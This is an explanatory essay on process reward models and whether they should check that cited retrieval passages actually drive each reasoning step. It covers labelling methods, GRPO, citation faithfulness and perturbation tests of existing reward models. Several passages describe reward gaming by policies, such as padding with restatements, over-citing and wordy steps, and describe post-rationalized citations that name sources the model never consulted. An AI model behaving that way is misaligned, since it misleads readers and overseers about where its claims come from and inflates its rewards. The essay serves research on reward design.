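# Should process reward models check that cited evidence actually drives each step?

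## What a process reward model checks and what it leaves out

A process reward model (PRM) gives a numerical score to each step of a reasoning text. The text is usually a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps a large language model writes to reach an answer. Developers use the scores as a reward in training or to pick the best of several finished answers. They first built PRMs for school and competition mathematics, but now also apply them to models that search for documents and cite them. A step that cites a document, unlike a line of algebra, raises the question of whether the document influenced what the model wrote. Whether a PRM should test for that influence, and whether any practical test can, is an open design question.

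### Outcome rewards and step rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy (the model in training) writes answers, a verifier (any program or model whose verdict serves as a reward or a filter) scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. The simplest verifier gives an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run code against its tests, without anyone reading the response. This method doesn't work when a question has several good answers or no answer key.

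It also doesn't check anything before the last line. Suppose the question is how many years before 2000 the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1932, so the answer is 68. A model that writes 1931 and then subtracts wrongly, getting 68 instead of 69, still gets the full reward. This is common on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a count in which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

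DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback. On grade-school word problems, the type of feedback made little difference to final answers, with 23.5% wrong after training on final answers alone and 22.3% wrong after training on human-written solutions. It made more difference to the reasoning. Among the problems it got right, a policy trained on final answers alone made at least one wrong step in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for a policy that had human solutions to imitate and a PRM as its reward. These rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

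### Where the step labels come from

A PRM needs examples of good and bad steps. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that contained false information or that the solver would have to undo to get the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from it onward as incorrect. OpenAI collected labels on a far larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and OpenAI released 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions.

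Human marks are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and compared each result with the known answer. If *c* of *N* completions end correctly, the "soft" label for the step is *c/N*, and the "hard" label is 1 whenever *c* is at least 1. A false step such as "the bridge opened in 1931" can therefore get a hard label of 1 if just one of the eight completions makes a subtraction error that happens to give the correct answer, 68.

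Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that completion labels measure the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. They trained the same kind of PRM on different labels and tested how well each version found the first wrong step in a solution. They scored this with F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples scored 56.5, the one trained on labels from another language model scored 46.5, and the one trained on 860,000 samples with completion labels scored 40.1. When the same PRMs had to choose the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with completion labels first at 65.9% and human labels last at 64.9%. A simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three. A PRM can therefore be good at finding errors but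 mediocre at choosing answers, which matters when judging an extra check by its effect on accuracy.

Current practice mixes these methods. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the labels into human, automatic and mixed. It also describes PRMs that output only a number, PRMs that write a critique of the step before scoring it, and PRMs that derive step scores from final outcomes without step labels.

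### Ranking answers and training a policy

A developer can use a PRM to rank answers without changing the policy. The developer samples many solutions to one problem, has the PRM score every step, combines the step scores for each solution and keeps the top solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, while Wang and colleagues used the lowest one. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only for ranking, and it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems.

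When a process reward model is used in training, its scores change the policy, so what it checks matters more. Wang and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each step and raised one small model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with a learned reward for the whole answer raised it to 81.8%.

Many developers now do such training with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of answers to each question, 64 in that work, and the algorithm rates each answer against its own group:

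*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the group gives the policy no signal about which answers to favour. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, in which a PRM scores every step and the algorithm standardises those scores across the group. Each word's advantage is then the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later steps.

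### The cited step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages that a search adds to its input. Early systems searched once, before the model began to write, but newer ones let it search as it reasons. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a typical newer system. Its policy model writes a thought, issues a query when it lacks a fact, receives three passages, and repeats this until it commits to an answer. If the system numbers the passages, the policy model can cite them in any step.

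Suppose such a model answers the bridge question. The second passage gives the opening year, and the model writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 [2]". The bridge is famous, and the model could also have produced the year from its training data alone.

This step passes a correctness score because it is true and leads to 68. It also has support, meaning that the cited passage, read on its own, backs what the step says. Neither fact establishes reliance, which means that the cited passage influenced the step, so that altering the passage would tend to alter the step. The model may have taken the year from passage 2, or it may equally have recalled the year and then attached a passage that fitted, which is known as post-rationalization. The text is the same in both cases, so a scorer given only the text has to give them the same score. Under GRPO the two answers then receive equal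 rewards, and training favours neither.

When a model already knows the answer or can guess it, it can cite a source that supports the answer without relying on that source. But if the question had been about a village footbridge absent from the training data, the model could hardly have got the year without reading the source, so a supported citation would be decent evidence of reliance.

The criteria that developers write for PRMs do not make this distinction. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, has a rubric that requires a good step to be correct, verifiable, appropriate to the steps before it, and sensible in direction. The bridge step meets all four criteria, wherever the year came from. Common knowledge is enough to make a step verifiable, so the step passes whether the model recalled the year or read it in the source. Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed step evaluation and sorted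 its criteria into groundedness in the given material, validity, coherence, and utility for reaching the answer. Groundedness is close to support. Some measures of utility test for influence by comparing how well a model predicts the answer with and without the step, but they measure the step's influence on the answer and leave open what produced the step. The same survey notes that researchers use "faithfulness" both for text that agrees with its input and for text that accurately reports the model's internal process, which causes a good deal of confusion about citations.

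Kim and colleagues wrote their rubric for RAG, so it went further than most. They had a language model label 109,664 steps as good or bad, with instructions to treat any claim missing from the retrieved documents as a hallucination and to fail any answer not preceded by a successful search. Of all the rules in these rubrics, the last comes closest to requiring that an answer rely on the evidence, but a policy can satisfy it by searching, ignoring the results and answering from memory. The attention to documents still improved ranking. With 128 candidate answers per question, picking the candidate that *VersaPRM* or a mathematics PRM scored highest often did worse than a majority vote. Using the new PRM to weight the votes beat the plain majority on all three question sets, for instance by 46.5 to 43.9 on F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

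### The proposal, its hopes and its critics

The proposal is to add evidence to what a step reward measures. It comes in two forms:

- A support check compares the text of a step with the text of its cited source. For the bridge, a verifier reads passage 2 and looks for the year.
- A reliance check alters the evidence or the reasoning, runs or scores the model again, and measures the change. For the bridge, a program changes 1932 to 1936 in passage 2 and puts the question again. If the step now reads 1936, the passage was probably driving it. If it still reads 1932 and still cites passage 2, memory probably was.

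Only the reliance check tests whether the cited evidence actually drives each step. The argument for using a support check anyway is that it is simple, and that a policy that must back its claims will get more reward by reading the passages than by guessing, at least when it doesn't already know the answer.

Advocates of checking reliance hope first for citations that show honestly where claims came from. A reader takes "[2]" to mean that the claim came from that document and would change if the document did. Suppose a company revises its refund rules, and a model recites the old rules from memory while citing the manual. The model was never following the manual, though its citations looked perfect until the revision. A check that the source supports the claim would catch the mismatch after the revision, but it would give the model a full score as long as memory and manual agreed. Support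 is still enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a date, because with the passage open in front of them, it doesn't matter how the model produced the sentence. The case for checking reliance is strongest where sources change, or where the model's memory is stale or wrong.

The other hope is for fewer lucky or memorised steps, and Kim and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained two policies from the same pool of sampled reasoning, choosing the preferred steps by final answers alone for one and with the PRM's help for the other. With the PRM, the share of correct answers that contained a flawed step fell from 40.3% to 26.8%, and correct answers rose from 447 to 474 out of 1,500 questions. I would treat the drop in flawed steps with some caution, if only because the same labelling model, using the same rubric, supplied the PRM's training labels and counted the flaws.

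 Nobody altered a passage in this comparison, so well-supported steps from memory would have counted as sound in both policies.

Critics worry that a reliance check would take too much compute, add noise and be open to gaming. A PRM already needs a verdict on every step, and Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. A reliance check adds at least one more run or scoring of the model for each alteration. To measure noise in existing step labels, Kim and colleagues had a second, stronger model relabel 500 of their steps and measured agreement by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for the 50 reasoning steps in the sample. Since the two models' labels barely agreed on reasoning steps when judged from their text, a reward that also depends on how the policy responds to an edit may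 be even noisier.

The worry that policies will game PRMs predates evidence checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking final answers with programs took the learned, foolable judge out of training, and that a PRM puts one back at every step. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that PRMs learn from imperfect labels and that policies can exploit the resulting quirks. Zheng and colleagues expect policies to produce long, empty steps and confident phrasing. They found that length varies more between steps than between solutions, but this is weak support for their prediction, since steps differ in length for many reasons unrelated to gaming. Evidence checks would create new ways to game the reward. Under a support check, a policy could cite five passages where one would do, in the hope that something fits. Under a reliance check, it could learn to copy whatever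 the passage contains, including a wrong date that it would otherwise have corrected from memory.

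## What it means for evidence to drive a step

We can try to test whether a model relies on a passage by changing a date in it, say from 1932 to 1936, and asking the question again. How we interpret the result depends on what counts as a passage influencing a step, which is hard to decide when the model has more than one way of arriving at the same sentence.

### Faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

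- The model retrieved the document and had it as context.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation is faithful only if the passage supports the step and the model relied on the passage to write it. If a model misreads passage 2 and writes 1923, it has relied on the passage, but its citation is unfaithful because the passage doesn't support that year.

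Wallat and colleagues use the question of Germany's capital as an example. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model is faithful if it takes the answer from the document about the capital and cites that document. A model that post-rationalizes answers "Berlin" from memory and, on their account, looks for support in some shallow way, perhaps by matching the word. It may cite the night-life document, which a reader can spot as a mistake. But if it cites the document about the capital, nobody can tell from the text that the answer came from memory, as with the bridge. They think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

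"Causal effect" is hard to test directly, so they add two conditions that any faithful citation must satisfy. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement by another route, such as other evidence or its own memory. And if someone adds irrelevant documents while the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was. (Their own experiment tested the second of these, by planting text in unrelated documents.)

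The condition about altered information has an exception that makes it hard to apply. Suppose a program deletes the year from passage 2 and the model still writes 1932. The model may never have used the passage, or it may have used it the first time and fallen back on memory once the year was gone. Both explanations are compatible with the condition and produce the same output. This is why Wallat and colleagues conclude that judging faithfulness takes knowledge of the process as well as the citation. A reliance check that sees only outputs can find good evidence that a passage mattered, but it has much more trouble showing that a passage didn't.

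### Necessity and sufficiency

A reward must also be a number, and *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes one from the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the preceding text. A program can therefore put different passages before a finished step and calculate how likely the model would have been to write that step after each one, without generating any new text.

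Evidence is necessary for a step to the extent that removing it makes the step less likely:

*necessity = log p(step | all passages) − log p(step | all passages except the cited ones)*

It is sufficient to the extent that the step stays likely when nothing else is left:

*sufficiency = log p(step | only the cited passages) − log p(step | all passages)*

In both cases the question and the earlier steps stay in the input. *SelfCite* adds the two scores, which cancels the term computed with all the passages.

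The figures in this version of the bridge example are invented. With every passage in place, the model gives "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" a probability of 0.98. Without passage 2, the probability is still 0.95 because the model learned the date in training. The log-probability (using natural logarithms) drops by 0.03. The village footbridge was not in the training data, so its opening year has a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.05 without it, a drop of 2.89 in log-probability. Each drop is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The passage made the footbridge step 18 times as likely but the Sydney step only about 1.03 times as likely.

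Sufficiency doesn't distinguish these two steps. If keeping only the cited passage leaves the probabilities at 0.98 and 0.90, both steps score zero, normally the best score to expect. The Sydney step would score nearly as well if the only remaining passage were irrelevant. Sufficiency is more useful for detecting incomplete citations. If a step compares the ages of two obscure bridges and cites a source for only one of them, removing that source may cause a large drop in the step's probability, but the source alone won't make the step likely.

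These scores also depend on the exact wording of the step. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make this point about training documents in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, using the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the answer to 3,475,000 meters, the original wording would have become less likely but the content would be the same. If the answer became "at least 3,000 kilometers", the model would have lost information. Removing a passage that supplied only a step's phrasing can therefore cause a sizeable drop in the step's probability, even when the fact came from the model's memory.

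### Where removal misleads

Removal goes wrong most obviously when two passages state the same fact. If a council leaflet and a newspaper article both give the footbridge's opening year and the model cites the leaflet, removing the leaflet might lower the probability by only 0.02, from 0.90 to 0.88, because the article still gives the year. By this score, the leaflet mattered even less than the passage about the Sydney bridge, even though the model needs either the leaflet or the article to give the year.

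The remembered date has the same structure, with the model's memory in place of the newspaper. Both are cases of overdetermination, where the model has two bases for the step and either would be enough on its own.

Philosophers have worked on such cases since the 1970s, when David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but that causation can occur without it. In the standard example, which philosophers call preemption, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, while the other sees the trigger move and holds back. The dictator would have died either way, so his death doesn't depend on the shot, even though the shot plainly caused it. In symmetric overdetermination,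 both assassins fire and both shots are fatal. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about what caused the death in that case, and he didn't use it to test theories.

When the model also has the year in memory, it may still take 1932 from the passage and leave its memory unused. It may instead take the year from memory and leave the passage unused, which is post-rationalization. Or both may make the model more likely to write 1932. All three cases could give a drop of 0.03. The ambiguity matters less with two matching passages, since a reader rarely cares which one the model took the year from, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model used neither.

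That mistake can be common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy of a required fact outside the place listed as the evidence. They then covered up evidence and asked four models the questions again. When the input contained a copy, 76–94% of correct answers stayed correct after only the listed place was covered. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct at that point but became wrong once every known copy was covered. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 3.7–10.1%. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, all from questions chosen because copies existed, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is large in every model.

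Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a masking test might be used to answer: whether one region is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact at all, and which copy of the fact the model read. Masking one region addresses the first question and masking every copy addresses the second, but no combination of masks can answer the third. Finding every copy is also difficult in practice. Masking the copies found by their automatic detector reduced survival, closing 78% of the gap to masking every annotated copy, but across whole documents the detector found only about half of the pages with copies. Masking also cannot remove a fact from the model's memory.

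Andreas and Guenther (2022) offer a different theory of causation. They set aside the information that the effect occurred and ask whether the effect follows from the cause, rather than what would have happened without the cause. This resembles the sufficiency score, and it handles the leaflet and the newspaper well, since the year follows from either. But when applied to a language model, it runs into the bicycle repair problem, because almost any passage will seem sufficient for a fact the model already knows.

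Removing a passage also misleads when an earlier step has already copied the fact from it. For example, a model might write "The bridge opened in 1932 [2]", and then "so it opened 68 years before 2000 [2]". A program that deletes passage 2 but leaves the first sentence in the input will find the second as likely as before, because the year is still in the input. Chuang and colleagues score statements this way, leaving earlier ones in place. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates each source's effect from many random deletions, has the same limitation. If a response states that someone was born in 1990 and is 34 years old, the method may find a source for the birth year but none for the age.

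The causal theories are more helpful here. Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence connects them. The passage is therefore a cause of the subtraction, because the subtraction depends on the earlier sentence, which depends on the passage. More recent theories write such dependences as equations and test a causal path by holding fixed whatever lies *off* the path. The earlier sentence is on the path, so leaving it in place blocks the passage's effect. A checker could test each link separately, or delete the passage and have the model redo its reasoning from the start. Redoing the reasoning captures the whole effect, but the new reasoning may contain no step to compare with the old one.

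### Deleting a passage or changing what it states

Lewis's later theory suggests a better test for remembered facts. In 2000 he proposed that one event influences another if changing *how* the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If the major had stayed silent, they would still have advanced on the sergeant's order. But they advanced because of the major's order, since they would have followed a different order from him, whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference.

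In the bridge example, changing the year in the passage can also show that the model uses the passage over its memory, even where deleting the passage would have changed nothing. This is the main reason to change a passage rather than delete it when a model can probably answer from memory.

This test isn't conclusive either. A model that took 1932 from the passage can still fail, because 1936 may conflict with what it learned in training and it may not change its answer. A model that first answered from its training can pass by switching to the year in the altered passage. If the newspaper still has the original year, the test mostly shows how the model resolves conflicts between sources. The size of the change also matters, since a model might accept 1936 but treat 1736 as a misprint. Lewis counted only alterations that were not too distant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes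 that this requires a measure of distance, which is hard to supply.

The wording around the changed fact can interfere too. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) controls for this with two passages that differ only in the asserted fact, which agrees with the model's memory in one and contradicts it in the other. Other passages assert the same conflicting fact as a genuine update, or with unsupported authority. Averaging over them would hide the difference between a model that accepts real corrections and one that accepts any claim.

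Deleting evidence doesn't require adding a falsehood to the text, but it can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* gives an example in which a sentence about Charlie is followed by one that begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, who was mentioned earlier, which creates a false claim about John.

Even a clean alteration can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine testing a model that classifies the sentiment of single words by replacing the word with a blank symbol. The blank never appeared in training, so the model's response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. They argue that the replacement certainly caused the change in output, but that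 people will mistake the size of the change for a measure of what the model learned to rely on. Their remedy was to include inputs with blanks in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. Another remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words, as in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), where a second language model predicts the replacements.

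Rewording a question can change a model's answer about as often as changing a fact in it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The researchers' explanation is that every edit is a compound treatment, which changes both the intended fact and the wording, and the model may be responding to the wording.

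The usual answer is a control edit, a comparable alteration made elsewhere, whose effect one subtracts:

*effect of the evidence = change after the target edit − change after the control edit*

If changing the year lowers the log-probability of the footbridge step by 2.89, and changing the architect's name in the same passage lowers it by 0.30 (again, invented figures), then subtracting the 0.30 baseline leaves 2.59 as the effect of the year. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, want every such test to report its baseline and show that the baseline is zero where it should be.

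Subtracting an average may not be enough for a step reward, though. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average, but by 26.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Accuracy rose on other questions, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The questions with lower accuracy varied from model to model. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. This variation is tolerable when comparing averages, but a reward scores individual steps, so it would need several control edits for each step, or repeated runs, before a small difference was reliable.

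### Does a justified step need to rely on its source?

Even if a checker could tell exactly which steps relied on their sources, it would still be unclear whether a true, well-supported step is worse because it came from memory.

One can argue, by analogy with proof, that evidence can support a step without having driven it. A proof is valid even if its author guessed the key lemma and worked out the argument later, and a reader can check it without knowing that. Worledge and colleagues draw a related distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that back an output, and contributive attribution, which finds the training documents that shaped it. The same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it.

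*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to the stored beliefs of AI agents. When one belief turns out to be false, a verifier checks which others lose their support. It classes a dependence as strict if the support runs through the failed belief, and weak if, for instance, independent evidence would still establish the claim. The test considers only the grounds for a claim, regardless of how the agent came to write it down. On this view, penalizing the Sydney step would penalize a model for knowing when the bridge opened.

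The analogy with proof works only for readers who can check whether the cited document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and that check can take expertise. Readers without that expertise have to treat the citation as testimony about where the claim came from, or what Khan and Bhuyan call a promise about provenance. If the promise is false, they give a model's guess from memory the authority of a statute or a clinical guideline. A support check would catch many bad guesses, but it is likely to be least reliable on these complex documents.

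Provenance also matters when the reader takes a step as an account of how the model decided. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) observes that a model's legal verdict can cite a real authority and describe it accurately without depending on it. Suppose a verdict denies someone a benefit, and they show on appeal that the cited rule doesn't apply. If the rule supported the verdict but didn't drive it, rerunning the model without the rule will produce the same refusal, and the person still won't know the real reason.

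*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and counts a compliance ruling that cites paragraph 7 of a document as valid only if removing paragraph 7 would change the ruling. This is too strict. If paragraphs 7 and 12 each prohibit the transaction, removing either one leaves the ruling unchanged, so neither citation is valid, though a careful lawyer would cite both. It would be more reasonable to require that the ruling change when all the cited paragraphs are removed together.

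The two sides of this dispute are concerned with what epistemologists call propositional and doxastic justification. A claim has propositional justification if there are good reasons for it, and a person's belief has doxastic justification if the person holds it *because* of those reasons. The proof analogy shows that a step can have propositional justification even if the cited evidence didn't drive it, and that is enough for a line of algebra or a date that the reader can confirm. But "I refused the claim because of rule 12" asserts doxastic justification, and it is false if the rule had no influence. So the case for checking reliance depends on what kind of claim the steps make and who will read them.

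### Reliance and the true answer

Whether a model relies on evidence is separate from whether that evidence bears on the true answer. If the leaflet misprints the footbridge's opening year and the model copies the misprint, the model has relied entirely on the leaflet and its answer is wrong. If the leaflet is accurate but the model ignores it and guesses, the evidence was relevant but had no effect. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for their medical questions. Their method detects whether a model is especially sensitive to a patient's gender, but leaves open whether it should be, since gender does matter for some diagnoses.

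Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, show how a reward can confuse the two. In their system a model answers a case, reads a hypothetical variation on the evidence, and then answers the original case again. That a variation changes the answer, they point out, doesn't establish that the original answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy from the second look is

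*gain = P(wrong answer becomes right) − P(right answer becomes wrong)*

Suppose that out of 100 cases, the second look corrects 8 wrong answers and makes 5 correct answers wrong. The net gain is 3 correct answers, but a reward that only counts changed answers would count all 13 changes as successes, including the 5 that introduced errors.

A check can avoid this by requiring the *right* response to each alteration. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes such a test. In one example, one passage names Mara Lin as the founder of a museum and another gives her birthplace. The experimenters remove the second passage, so the right response is now that the evidence doesn't establish where she was born. An agent that still names the city fails, even if it remembers the city correctly. The tested agent kept its answer through 92.21% of the edits that preserved meaning,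 but responded properly to only 69.36% of the edits that changed meaning. Scoring answers this way requires someone to know what the altered evidence supports, which is easy for a swapped year and much harder for a clause missing from a contract.

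## Tests of what existing reward models respond to

Researchers can test a reward model in much the same way as a policy, by altering part of its input and measuring how the score changes. Most of these tests use mathematics problems, which have no cited sources, but the tests show which parts of the input a score depends on.

### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models on five sets of mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. Three were PRMs: two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The fourth, also based on Llama 3.1, was an outcome reward model, which learns to judge solutions by their final answers. The researchers altered the input in several ways:

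- They removed the question and left the solution.
- They removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.
- They paired the solution with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones and left the solution as it was.

Removing the question generally changed the smaller Skywork PRM's scores least. A mismatched question changed them more, and random numbers changed them more still. Among the deletions, keeping only the final answer had the largest effect. Xu and colleagues plotted these changes without giving averages, so the clearest figures come from a second test, in which the reward model was used to pick the best of several solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly, averaged over four problem sets.

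| What the PRM read | Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama-based PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the Skywork PRM still added 1.7 points, down from 2.1, and the Llama-based PRM added 6.3, down from 8.2. Xu and colleagues call these losses minor, though the Llama-based PRM lost almost a quarter of its benefit. With the wrong question, using that PRM gave worse results than using none.

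They conclude that reward models score solutions on consistency and hardly use the question to understand the problem. A milder explanation is that solutions usually repeat the facts in the question. If a solution begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back", a reader can guess most of the question and check the arithmetic without it. The PRM's strong response to random numbers also shows that it compares the solution with the question when both are present. It responds much more to a question that contradicts the solution than to a missing question.

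If a process reward model (PRM) gives a solution almost the same score when the question is removed, it must be computing that score mostly from the solution itself. There is no reason to presume that it gives retrieved passages more weight than the question. If it doesn't, a policy can leave its evidence unused and lose almost no reward. Such a PRM may well lower the score of a step that says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 when the cited passage says 1936, but if the passage is missing, the step still reads like a good step.

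This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues didn't delete any retrieved passages, and a PRM trained on search-based answers might respond more strongly. A developer could easily test this by scoring the same steps with and without their passages.

### Whether the finding holds for other PRMs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these alterations on the larger Skywork PRM and on Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They reported average changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07, while changing the numbers in the question lowered it by 0.85. For Skywork, the drops were 0.20 and 0.45. The finding therefore holds clearly for the Qwen PRM and less clearly for Skywork.

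The results for mismatched questions are hard to use because the paper's table and text conflict. The table gives average drops of 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, but the text describes Skywork as reliably penalizing the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it.

They also inserted an assumption that had no basis in the question, such as that two numbers were both greater than 20. This alteration is closer to the problem of unused evidence. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average, although many individual solutions kept high scores. Skywork's fell by only 0.15, less than when the question was missing. A PRM like Skywork might also give a high score to a step whose premise appears in none of the retrieved passages.

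Reordering the steps can affect scores more than removing the question does. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. They reordered steps without placing any step before something it depended on. For the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.381 to about 0.229, and 32.8% of solutions gained more than a tenth in score. Some of this may be a fair response to damaged reasoning, because human reviewers judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid. The researchers say they filtered such cases out. Their control edit, inserting neutral filler, lowered the correlation by only 0.012.

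All of these PRMs are open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and larger scorers may behave differently. The weaknesses also vary so much between PRMs that a test of one is a poor guide to another.

### Length and other features unrelated to correctness

If a PRM's score comes mostly from the solution text, it may depend on features of that text unrelated to correctness. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether length is one such feature in *CoLD*. They lengthened steps without changing the content, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword it, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. In their causal model, a step's content determines both its length and its correctness, and both affect the score, though only correctness should.

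Their correction uses a second network, the bias estimator, whose output they train to follow the length of the step. They add random noise to its input so that it can't rely much on the meaning. If *r* is the PRM's score and *b* is the estimator's output, then

*corrected score = r × b − c × b − α × length*

where *c* and *α* are constants that the developer chooses. The last term is a plain penalty for every additional word or part of a word. In the full version, they also train the PRM together with the estimator and penalize any correlation between the PRM's score and length.

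They then used the corrected PRM to choose among 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Average accuracy on two problem sets rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 tokens. The plain length penalty alone reached 58.2%. With two smaller policies, the full correction added only 1.1 points.

Tiwari and colleagues found almost no bias toward length. Making steps wordier lowered the average score by 0.01 for the Qwen PRM and 0.03 for Skywork. Yet when Zheng and colleagues applied a version of their correction to the same Qwen PRM, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.7%. Choosing shorter solutions may help even when the PRM has no length bias, since a long solution has more places to go wrong. The gain in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the direct comparison of short and long versions.

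Adding whole steps is different from adding words, and here the way a developer combines the step scores matters. Shihab and colleagues inserted steps that merely restated or rechecked earlier ones, and 47.6% of solutions gained more than a tenth in score from the Qwen PRM. They show that if the score for a solution is the average of its *k* step scores, then adding *m* steps changes it by

*change = m / (k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)*

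If four steps average 0.70 and a policy adds two restatements that score 0.90 each, the solution's average score rises by about 0.07 without any new reasoning. If the developer uses the lowest step score instead, as Tiwari and colleagues did for the Qwen PRM, an added step can't raise the solution's score unless it changes the scores of other steps. The same arithmetic would apply if a policy padded its solution with easy, well-supported cited steps to raise its average.

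*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the causal model from length to any feature unrelated to correctness, including style and stock phrases. In the paper's account, such a feature influences how a policy writes its reasoning and also makes annotators more likely to mark a step as good. A PRM trained on those labels then learns to reward the feature itself. The paper calls this reward hacking, though in its experiments the term means only that a PRM gives a wrong step a high score. In one example, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required *x* to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

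To find these features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for features whose activity differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They then set each suspect feature to a range of values, recomputed the PRM's score for each value, and averaged the results:

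*adjusted score = sum over values z of (score with the feature set to z) × (share of steps with value z)*

If the impossible step scores 0.97 with the feature on and 0.40 with it off, and half of all steps have the feature on, its adjusted score is 0.685, so a sound step can outrank it more easily. The 0.40 and the half are invented for this example.

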